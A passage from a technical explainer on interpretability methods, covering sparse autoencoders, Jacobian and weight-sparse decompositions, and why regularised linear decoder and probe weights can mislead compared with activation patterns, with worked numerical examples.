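|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | None | 4 |
| A, then B | (8, 4, 2, 1) | (15, 5, 9, 3) | Half | 4 |
| H, then H/4 | (8, 4, 2, 1) | (8, 4, 2, 1) | None | 1 |

The first block's output is sparse only because its input is a row of H. The second block uses sparse weights to compute the same function as the first, but every output still depends on every input. In the third block, two full matrices undo each other, so the dependence of outputs on inputs is sparse even though the weights and signals are not.

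### Two matrices with a sparse code between them

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for sparse signals in a trained network. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Under this hypothesis, a single unit helps represent many features, but only a few features are present in any one input.

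Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE for an activation vector x as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder W_enc turns x into a code z, which usually has many more entries than x. The decoder W_dec turns the code back into a reconstruction x̂, and the two vectors b are learned offsets. Training minimises

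‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖_1

The L1 penalty applies to the code, so both matrices can stay dense. Without it, an autoencoder with a code wider than x could reconstruct x perfectly in infinitely many ways. The penalty also discourages rotations of the code, which don't change the equal ridge penalties in a linear autoencoder.

The second equation explains why researchers read the columns of the decoder. If d_j is column j, then

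x̂ = b_pre + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

Most entries of the code are zero, so the SAE represents x as a sum of a few columns. To interpret a column, a researcher looks for what the texts with the largest z_j have in common. Each column is a direction in the language model's activation space, so the researcher can also add it to the activations and see how the output changes.

For example, suppose the offsets are zero, the decoder's columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x = (3, 4). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct x exactly, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5, so the penalty is lower for the code that uses only one column. This comparison is fair only if the columns have the same length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the codes.

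### Shrinkage and the TopK code

The L1 penalty shrinks the code just as it shrinks weights. In the example with λ = 1, the third entry minimises (5 − z)² + z, which gives 4.5 instead of 5. The SAE therefore underestimates how strongly each feature is present.

Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. With k = 1, the code in the example would be (0, 0, 5).

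Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the shrinkage in a toy network with known features. The network had to squeeze 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well and dropped the others. Bal trained SAEs with 128 code units on the network's activations, froze the choice of active units, and adjusted their values to minimise the reconstruction error. With about four active units per input, the values in the L1 code rose by 22.5% on average, and the error fell by 91%. The TopK values were not optimal either, since adjusting them reduced the error by 65%, but they changed by only −0.05% on average, so they were not consistently too low.

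At this sparsity, TopK found a matching decoder column for all 22 features in each of three training runs, while L1 found one for 77% on average. Allowing 13 active units instead of four made TopK's reconstruction error about 34 times smaller, but it then matched only 11% of the features. Better reconstruction can therefore come with worse directions, though the size of this effect is uncertain. When Bal retrained the SAEs under stricter computing settings, the version with 13 active units matched 18 of the 22 features.

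An SAE can have a column that matches a feature and still fail to detect that feature. In the retrained SAE with four active units, two of the 22 features matched a column almost perfectly, but the corresponding code unit never became active when the feature was present. The toy network had stored each of these features as the exact opposite of another feature. The SAE used one column for both features in each pair, and ReLU let the code unit respond to only one of them. Forcing the unit to a negative value could still produce the other feature. Interpreting a code unit therefore requires checking the encoder, which determines when the unit is active, as well as the column, which determines what it writes.

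TopK also works at a much larger scale. Gao and colleagues used it to train an SAE with 16 million code units on GPT-4's activations. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's units can stop activating, but their training method reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions leave out information that affects GPT-4's predictions.

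### SAE penalties in the language model's own training

An SAE trained on a finished language model has to work with whatever activations it finds. In a small experiment, researchers trained the model and its SAEs together, so that the model could learn activations that are easier to decompose. They added the following term to the usual prediction loss:

(1/L) Σ λ_i (reconstruction error_i / ‖X_i‖ + sparsity penalty_i)

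The sum runs over the L places with an SAE, before and after each transformer block, and X_i contains the activations at the i-th place. Dividing by ‖X_i‖ prevents the model from lowering the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations.

The model was a version of GPT-2 with four layers and activation vectors of only 64 numbers, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. After training, the researchers discarded the SAEs and trained new ones on this model and on a control model trained without the extra term. They did this for ten pairs of models. With about 50 active code units, replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed the regularised models' predictions less than the control models' at every layer on average, although at one layer it sometimes harmed them more.

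The regularised models also predicted text slightly better, but both kinds of model overfitted the small dataset, and the penalty may have helped only by reducing the overfitting. The researchers chose strong penalties to make the effect visible and did not test weaker ones. The evaluation also measures nearly the same thing as the penalty, so an improvement is unsurprising. A model could improve on this measure by merging several features into one code unit, which would make the code harder to interpret. The researchers saw no sign of this in the features they examined.

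### Penalising the derivatives

With one SAE before a fully connected block and another after it, the features on both sides may be readable, but each output feature may still depend on every active input feature. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together and penalise this dependence. They write the block in terms of the two codes:

s_y = e_y(f(d_x(τ_k(s_x))))

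From the inside out, τ_k keeps the k largest entries of the input code s_x, the decoder d_x turns them into activations, the network's own block f processes these, and the encoder e_y produces the output code s_y. If J is the Jacobian of this function, the training loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. For a block that multiplies by W_1, applies a nonlinear function φ and multiplies by W_2, the chain rule gives the Jacobian between active features as

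J = W_enc,y W_2 diag(φ′) W_1 W_dec,x

The language model's matrices W_1 and W_2 stay fixed, and training adjusts only the encoder and decoder on either side of them. As in descrambling, only the coordinates change. Here they are chosen for sparse dependence instead of smoothness, and there can be more of them than in the original space.

The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute during training. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 word fragments in a batch, it would have about a trillion entries. Because only k features are active on each side, at most k² entries per fragment can be nonzero, or 1,024 when k = 32. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the Jacobian that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs with the penalty on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the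 time needed to train two.

In Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian. At λ = 0.5, replacing activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores for the features were similar. In a smaller model, values of λ above about 1 degraded the reconstructions, almost entirely in the output SAE.

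A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, so a larger change to an input could have a large effect even when the derivative is near zero. To check this, the team subtracted 1 from individual input features, whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features, the derivative almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature. Most of the functions relating one input feature to one output feature were straight lines, and the penalty made this more common.

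The entries of J become small but not exactly zero, so a reader must still choose a threshold below which to ignore a connection. The method also handles only one fully connected block at a time. Farnik and colleagues found that the pairs of features with the largest derivatives were generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a subtle problem. Jacobians were sparser in trained networks than in randomised networks. A later section discusses this kind of control.

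### A sparse description of a different computation

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active units, and its dictionary (the set of decoder columns) can achieve this without matching anything in the network. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input. With a column for every possible activation vector, it could reconstruct everything perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing.

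Milder forms of the problem occur in practice. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. For example, describing a text about dogs with an "animal" column and a "dog" column takes two active units. Training can reduce this to one by adding the animal direction to the "dog" column. The "animal" unit then stays inactive on texts about dogs, an exception that comes from the penalty and not from the language model.

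The risk is greater when a sparse network replaces part of the model. A transcoder is a wide network with sparse activations, trained to imitate a fully connected block. It may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, a problem Olah (2025) compares to different sorting algorithms producing the same result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step shortcuts. The outputs were still right, but the intermediate steps were missing from the description.

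Olah suggests that matching the Jacobians of the original and the replacement might help. Jacobian SAEs avoid part of the problem because they differentiate the model's own block. But their dictionaries can still split or absorb features, and the sparse dependence they find holds only between the features in those dictionaries.

End-to-end training is meant to tie the dictionary more closely to the model's behaviour. It runs the rest of the model on the dictionary's reconstruction of one layer's activations, then compares the final outputs with the original model's, instead of comparing the activations themselves. This gives less weight to activity that the model never uses, but a model running on the reconstruction can still compute the same outputs in a different way from the original.

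### Writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves, so the description has to add up to the matrix that the network uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as

W ≈ U_1 V_1^T + U_2 V_2^T + … + U_C V_C^T

Each part reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions are orthogonal, and their number cannot exceed the rank of W. This decomposition can have more parts than W has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

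The goal is for the network to need only a few parts on any one input. A small trained network predicts each part's causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1. During training, each part is multiplied by a random factor between g_c(x) and 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. The loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between W and the sum of its parts
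- the change in the network's output when the random factors apply in every layer
- the same change when they apply in one layer at a time
- a penalty on the importances, Σ|g_c(x)|^p

The sparsity penalty applies to the importances, not the size of the parts, so it doesn't shrink the weights. An earlier method penalised the singular values of its parts, and in toy models the recovered weight vectors had only about 90% of their true length. With the new method, the figure was 99.3% in a network that stores five features in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 parts for this network's input matrix, but only five grew to a noticeable size, one for each column.

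The random factors also discourage feature splitting. Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional signal on unchanged, and a decomposition uses one part for inputs along (1, 0), another for inputs along (0, 1) and a third for inputs along the diagonal. For the input (1, 0), the first part alone gives the right output. But if the third part is treated as unimportant, training may leave it fully on, which adds (0.5, 0.5) to the output. The three parts also do not sum to the identity. When the team inserted such a layer into the toy network, the method found two parts for it.

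The result still depends on the strength of the penalty. In another toy network, 50 units compute 100 simple functions. At a suitable strength, the method split the input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 parts that were always active together, so they form a single mechanism. When the penalty was too strong, the method also split the output matrix into roughly one part per function. Here, a rise in reconstruction error showed that the penalty was too strong, but the right strength may be harder to identify in a large network. The method also works on one matrix at a time, so a researcher has to group the parts that belong together, which is easy only when the mechanism is already known.

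### Circuits that survive adversarial removal

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor of this method to a real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new method scales the supposedly unimportant parts by adversarial factors as well as random ones. An optimiser searches for the factors that damage the output most, and training then penalises that damage.

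The team allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of parts. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
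| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The important parts reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but the remaining gap is considerable.

The decomposition did not use more parts when the number available was raised eightfold, from half the main setting to four times that setting. Transcoders used more features when more were available. When trained in the usual way, layer by layer, they also needed more active units than the decomposition to reach the same accuracy. The decomposition's advantage in accuracy disappeared when Braun and colleagues varied the objectives used for training and testing. They found that transcoders trained end to end did well on their own objective but transferred poorly to others, and that their features were less coherent than the decomposition's parts.

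The adversarial test makes the most difference for circuits. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the parts needed for this prediction, once with adversarial factors and once without.

| Treatment of the other parts | Probability with 6 parts | Probability with 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strength | 0.969 | 0.999 |
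| Adversarial strength | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to read. One path carries information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other starts from "lost" and favours a pronoun. Both paths also appear in the larger circuit. But the six parts work only if the other parts don't interfere, and they predict "her" more confidently than the complete model does. Drori found the same weakness in circuits from weight-sparse transformers, and the adversarial search closely resembles the test a commenter proposed there.

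The 150-part circuit is more robust but too large for the team to have explained completely. The circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared in the princess circuit at the same positions. The circuit for closing an angle bracket had 158 parts. Removing two of these from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, so some parts have a large and specific effect.

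The decomposition as a whole is not robust to stronger attacks. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's grew from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, so it remains unclear how strong an attack a faithful description should survive.

A participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer that are all in use at every position, because it tells mechanisms apart by when the model needs them. This may already be a problem in the small model, where two attention parts that help it attend to the previous word are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of positions.

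### Two sparse factors for one matrix

The parts in these decompositions can still read from and write to every coordinate. Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, limits these connections by replacing a trained matrix W with a product BA of two sparse matrices. It minimises

average of ‖Wx − BAx‖² over sample inputs x, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

The matrix H from the start of this section shows why this can work. It has no zeros, and its SVD does not single out any directions because all its singular values are equal, but it is exactly the product of two sparse matrices. At 4 × 4, these factors together have as many nonzero entries as H, but for the corresponding 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, two factors need only 65,536 nonzero entries instead of more than a million. A trained matrix will rarely factor exactly in this way, so the method allows some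 error.

Row i of A gives the inputs to unit i, and column i of B gives the outputs it affects. The algorithm improves A and B in turn, each time keeping only as many entries as the budget allows. It does not penalise the size of the remaining weights or the number of units active at once.

The sample inputs determine which errors matter, as the training data did in descrambling. Without them, the method minimises ‖W − BA‖². Yan and colleagues compared the two versions on a matrix W from GPT-2, with a quarter as many nonzero entries in the factors as in W. The version with data had a larger relative error in the weights (0.415, compared with 0.366 without data) but preserved the model's predictions better.

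When used to replace single matrices in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data. Its circuits also reached the same performance with fewer connections and units. The number of units is the fairer comparison, as with weight-sparse transformers. Exact factorisations from an SVD or a random rotation needed more connections, as expected, because their factors are dense.

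Replacing all 48 attention and fully connected matrices in GPT-2's smallest version was harder, because the errors accumulated.

| Model | Nonzero weights in these matrices | Training or fitting data (word fragments) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 26.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 26.8 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Weight-sparse transformer trained from scratch | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

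The fine-tuned factors and the weight-sparse transformer gave circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the weight-sparse transformer's circuits barely harmed its performance, while the circuits from the factors remained effective.

Fine-tuning, however, trains the nonzero weights to predict text rather than reproduce W. The result is a modified version of GPT-2, and its circuits may differ from the original's. Even before fine-tuning, the factors are not unique. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the sample inputs, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed, and they present the circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure.

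## What a regularised weight says about its input

The weights of a linear map completely determine what it does to its input, but they can be badly misleading about which parts of the input carry the information it extracts. A map may need a large weight on an input that contains no information about the target.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem in brain decoders, whose weights researchers often read as a map of where the brain processes something. In their extreme example, a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the tissue that should have been removed. They argue that regularisation does not make such weights safer to interpret.

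### A large weight on an input without signal

Suppose one sensor records a signal s together with noise n, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x1 = s + n, x2 = n

The signal and the noise are independent and have unit variance. The task is to recover s, which equals x1 − x2, so least squares gives the weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although x2 contains no signal. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces the term with the same example.

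The weight of −1 correctly describes the map, whose output falls by 1 if x2 rises by 1 and x1 stays the same. The weight is also necessary for an accurate fit, because the best prediction from x1 alone, x1/2, has a mean squared error of 0.5. But it would be wrong to conclude from the weight that s is present in x2.

A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their average value on channel 1, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, with the same sign. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

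Similarly, DEERNet's first layer removes the slowly varying background, so the weights in each row must sum to nearly zero. Because some of these weights are there to cancel the background, a large weight at one time point does not show that the signal is strong at that time.

Other ways of measuring importance give similar results. Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy after shuffling one input across examples. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that it is above zero for a suppressor when the noise in the two inputs is positively correlated. In the two-sensor example, shuffling x2 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x1 raises it to 4. The result for x2 is a false positive if the question is which inputs contain s, but not if the question is which inputs the map relies on.

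### The example under ridge and lasso

The two inputs have a covariance matrix Σ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and their covariances with the target are c = (1, 0). Ridge regression gives the weights w = (Σ + λI)^-1 c. The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w1| + |w2|), which gives w = (1 − 2λ, 3λ − 1) for λ up to 1/3.

| Fit | Weights | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
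| Least squares | (1, −1) | s | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4s + 0.2n | 0.40 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.6s + 0.2n | 0.20 |
| Lasso, λ = 1/3 | (0.33, 0) | 0.33s + 0.33n | 0.56 |

Ridge never removes the suppressor, although the second weight, −1/(1 + λ) times the first, shrinks faster than the first.

The lasso does remove x2, at λ = 1/3, and someone reading its weights would correctly conclude that s is in the first input. But the output then contains as much noise as signal, and the error rises from 0 to 5/9. Most of that increase comes from removing x2, since no fit without it can have an error below 0.5. Selecting λ for accuracy would therefore give λ = 0, which keeps the suppressor.

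For very large λ, the ridge weights approach c/λ, so they point almost exactly along (1, 0). Increasing λ this far makes the prediction worse but makes the direction of the weights a better guide to where the signal is.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to leave the weights as they are and compute a second vector, the activation pattern. The weights give the output from the input, ŝ = w^T x. The pattern a does the reverse and describes how the output appears in the input:

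x = aŝ + ε, with ε uncorrelated with ŝ

Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over zero-mean data gives Σw = a Var(ŝ), so

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

For one output, the division changes only the scale, so computing Σw is enough. Entry j of this vector is the covariance between input j and the output. For a layer with several outputs y = Wx, the patterns are the columns of ΣW^T (WΣW^T)^-1. Haufe and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if no output is a linear combination of the others. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the pattern for a single output is proportional to the weights, so a reader can interpret the weights directly.

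In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights correspond to w and the decoder columns to a, so the decoder columns that researchers interpret are closer to patterns than to weights.

For the two sensors, least squares gives the pattern (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x1 alone. The ridge weights give (0.8 − 0.2, 0.4 − 0.2) = (0.6, 0.2), which has a nonzero entry for x2. The formula still works as it should, because the ridge output, 0.4s + 0.2n, contains the noise that makes up x2 and so covaries with it. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that noise left in the output will show up in the pattern, and recommend checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

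The filter factors of ridge regression explain the size of the leak. The ridge pattern is Σ(Σ + λI)^-1 c, which is the true pattern c with its component along each principal direction of the inputs multiplied by that direction's filter factor. In the example, ridge keeps 72% of the component along one direction and 28% along the other, which tilts the pattern away from (1, 0). Shrinking both components equally would have changed only the pattern's length. Treder, Shock and colleagues (2021) use this property in *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* when predicting people's ages from brain scans. Their correction for a common bias in such predictions multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the pattern they display keeps its shape however strong the correction is.

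Sparse weights don't produce sparse patterns either. The lasso weights (0.33, 0) have the pattern (0.67, 0.33), whereas the least-squares weights, neither of which is zero, have a pattern with one zero. If a researcher expects the signal to be in only a few inputs, Haufe and colleagues suggest penalising the pattern instead, by minimising

average of ‖x − aŝ‖² + λ‖a‖_1

over a, with the output ŝ fixed. They suggest smoothness penalties on the pattern for the same reason.

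For an unpenalised least-squares fit, the pattern is proportional to c, the covariance of each input with the target. Haufe and colleagues point out that c can be calculated without fitting the map. The pattern adds more information when the fit includes a penalty or when the researcher has no known target to compare the inputs with.

### How far the weights miss

Haufe and colleagues tested the argument in more dimensions by simulating 64 sensors on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, trained logistic regression to recognise the signal, and compared the results with the signal's true layout.

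| Logistic regression | Correlation of the weights with the true layout |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.76 |

The patterns computed from these weights had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, which did not differ significantly. All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Those large weights recurred across datasets and would have been statistically significant, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error.

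The penalties brought the weights closer to the true layout, which counts somewhat against the claim that regularisation doesn't make them more interpretable. The two-sensor example suggests that the ridge penalty helped because it turns the weights towards c. But even the ridge weights matched the true layout much less closely than the patterns did, and a reader could not have worked out from the weights alone which corner to distrust. The simulation also favours patterns, because its data followed the linear model that patterns assume and there were about 16 samples per sensor.

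Electrical currents spread as they pass through the head, so a small source in the brain should produce a smooth map on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a 59-electrode scalp recording of a resting person and tried to explain each map by a single source. The smooth patterns fit almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the jagged weights fit poorly, at 0.27 to 0.56. Smoothness penalties on decoder weights, which produce tidy brain maps, therefore impose on the weights an expectation that applies to the patterns.

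Researchers still use the method for brain recordings. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* multiplies classifier weights by the input covariance before interpreting them. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does the same, but reports only absolute values because regularisation, among other things, can still affect the signs of a pattern. Taking absolute values would not remove the leak in the two-sensor example, because x2's entry there is already positive (0.2).

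### A definition that gives penalties a role

Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, accept that noise distorts the weights but object that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from small samples. This objection is weaker for a single output, because the pattern requires only one covariance per input, not the whole matrix. They propose defining interpretability as a number and taking it into account when choosing the penalty strength.

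The definition assumes a true weight vector, the one that would solve the problem without noise. Refitting the decoder on different samples gives a set of weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. Interpretability is the average cosine of the angle between these vectors and the true one. It is the product of two quantities:

- reproducibility, the average cosine between the fitted vectors and their own mean direction
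- representativeness, the cosine between that mean direction and the true vector

To prove this, let m be the average of the fitted vectors. The length of m is the reproducibility, and the cosine of the angle between m and the true vector is the representativeness. Their product is the inner product of m with the true vector, which is the interpretability. Suppose two fits lie 40 and 80 degrees from the true vector, on the same side. Their mean direction is 60 degrees away, so representativeness is 0.5. Each fit is 20 degrees from the mean, so reproducibility is 0.94, and interpretability is 0.47. A method can therefore give nearly the same map every time even when that map is far from the true one.

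Kia and colleagues tried this on Haufe and colleagues' two-channel classifier, with (1, 0) as the true direction. They fitted a lasso at several strengths, using a different scale for λ from the one above. Performance is 1 minus the prediction error.

| λ | Direction of the weights | Performance | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.988 | 0.44 |
| 10 | (0.46, 0.87) | 0.988 | 0.45 |
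| 100 | (0.58, 0.81) | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 250 | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| 500 | (1, 0) | 0.929 | 1 |

λ = 10 gives the best accuracy by a small margin. The average of performance and interpretability is highest at λ = 500, where performance is 0.06 lower but the weights give exactly the true direction. Kia and colleagues conclude that a suitable penalty makes weights more interpretable if the researcher chooses its strength by the right criterion.

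The lasso recovers the true weights here because one of them is zero, so the result depends on already knowing the answer. The definition of the true weights is also partly circular. Without noise, channel 2 is always zero, so any weight on it would fit equally well. Kia and colleagues choose (1, 0) because it gives the classifier with the widest margin, which is the one with the smallest weights, so their definition already includes a ridge-like preference.

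By the same measure, the penalties in the two-sensor example bring the weights closer to (1, 0) but move the patterns away from it. With unlimited data, the cosine with (1, 0) rises from 0.71 for the least-squares weights to 0.89 for ridge and 1 for the lasso at λ = 1/3. For the patterns, it falls from 1 to 0.95 and 0.89. Researchers therefore have a reason to penalise more if they plan to interpret the weights, but only as much as accurate recovery of the signal requires if they plan to compute the pattern.

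In real data, the true weights are unknown. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, Kia and colleagues replace them with the difference between the average recordings in the two conditions, which is proportional to the pattern of a least-squares classifier. They first tested this substitute on simulated recordings with a known source. It overestimated interpretability, but the estimates rose and fell with the true value. Classifiers trained with two different penalty strengths predicted about equally well, but the weights of one matched the source clearly better. This is good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing the penalty strength.

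They then decoded whether 16 people were looking at faces or at scrambled images.

| Average over 16 people | λ chosen by accuracy | λ chosen by both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Reproducibility | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Representativeness | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The doubling of interpretability is less impressive than it looks, because Kia and colleagues used the same substitute to choose λ and to score the result. The rise in reproducibility is stronger evidence because measuring it doesn't require the substitute. They also considered looking directly at the difference of averages instead of using a decoder, but a standard test showed no significant differences in any of the 16 people, and the differences performed poorly as decoder weights, at 0.58.

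### Lasso among correlated inputs

Reproducibility is a particular problem for the lasso. If two inputs are identical, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same output and have the same L1 norm, so the lasso has no unique solution. If the inputs are nearly identical, the solution is unique but can depend on tiny differences in the sample.

For example, suppose two inputs have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the target are 0.80 and 0.79 in one sample and swapped in the next. With λ = 0.1, the fits are as follows.

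| Sample | Lasso weights | Ridge weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.70, 0) | (0.43, 0.33) |
| Second | (0, 0.70) | (0.33, 0.43) |

Someone reading the lasso weights would conclude from the first sample that only input 1 matters, and from the second that only input 2 does. The two fits make almost the same predictions, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that these conclusions are unreliable.

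Varoquaux, Gramfort and Thirion (2012), in *Small-sample Brain Mapping*, describe this as a common reason why sparse methods fail to find the relevant voxels. The lasso also cannot select more inputs than there are samples, which is a severe limit in brain imaging. The ridge penalty in the elastic net removes this limit and keeps correlated inputs together.

Another remedy is to fit the lasso many times and count how often it selects each input. In the randomised lasso, each fit uses a random 75% of the samples and halves the scale of randomly chosen inputs. This works poorly for large groups of correlated inputs. If each fit selects a different one of ten near-copies, each copy appears in only about a tenth of the fits, so none looks important even though every fit includes one of them. The three researchers therefore merge neighbouring, correlated voxels into new clusters before each fit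 and average the signal within each cluster.

Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, compared L1 and ridge penalties on 31 decoding tasks. Ridge-penalised decoders produced weight maps that were much more stable across different halves of the data than those from L1-penalised decoders, and averaging the maps from several fits made both kinds more stable. With averaging, an L1-penalised support vector machine predicted slightly better than the ridge-penalised decoders, so the most accurate decoder did not have the most stable map. Varoquaux and colleagues also caution against relying on stability alone, because a decoder that ignored the data and always returned the same map would be perfectly stable.

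### Probes on network activations

The same problem arises when the inputs are a network's activations. The classifiers that Han and colleagues trained on activations are linear probes. An accurate probe shows that information about a concept is available in the activations, but its weight vector need not be the direction in which the network represents the concept, because some of the weights may only cancel other features that vary with the concept.

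In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in image networks by planting concepts in the data, such as a timestamp on some photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in some X-rays of hands. They compared pairs of images with and without the concept to measure how it changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern matched this change better than the weights of a standard probe did, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. The probe's weights also depended on the strength of its penalty.

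The pattern uses the concept labels rather than the probe's output. With two classes, it is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. This calculation involves no penalty, so regularisation does not affect the result. In the two-sensor example, the corresponding vector is c = (1, 0) for any λ.

This vector, however, describes the activations rather than the probe. Gjølbye and colleagues stress this distinction when they extend patterns to nonlinear models. They approximate the model around a given input with a linear one and compute the pattern from the approximation's output, arguing that using the true labels would explain the task rather than the model. Their formula removes a suppressor from a nonlinear example, but the calculation uses the full dataset's covariances for the neighbourhood of the input. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary about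 equally in every direction, so the pattern becomes proportional to the local weights again.

Researchers steer a language model by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations, and they often reuse a probe's weights as that direction. In the two-sensor example, adding the weights (1, −1) has the same effect as raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1, which also affects any later layer that uses n. Adding the pattern (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. However, a direction that describes how a concept appears in the activations may still not be the best one for changing the network's behaviour.

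*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines this in three families of language models. It varies the direction continuously from a probe adjusted for the covariance of the activations to the plain difference of averages. It then measures how well each direction detects a concept and how well it steers the model at a fixed level of side effects. Increasing a ridge penalty moves a probe's weights along a similar path, from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) in the example, so the choice of λ affects whether the direction is better suited to detection or steering.

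Steering directions and probe weights also transfer differently between models. If a linear map M converts one model's activations into another's, the steering direction a becomes Ma, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. For example, doubling the scale of one coordinate doubles that entry of the steering direction and halves the probe's weight on it.

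## Tests of whether a regularised matrix is more interpretable

A penalty can make a matrix smoother, sparser or lower in rank without making it easier to understand, so interpretability needs a test that the penalty doesn't directly optimise. Circuit size and single-weight tests, covered earlier, suit networks with sparse weights. The tests below apply more widely, but each can give a good result for a description that explains little.

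### Agreement across training runs

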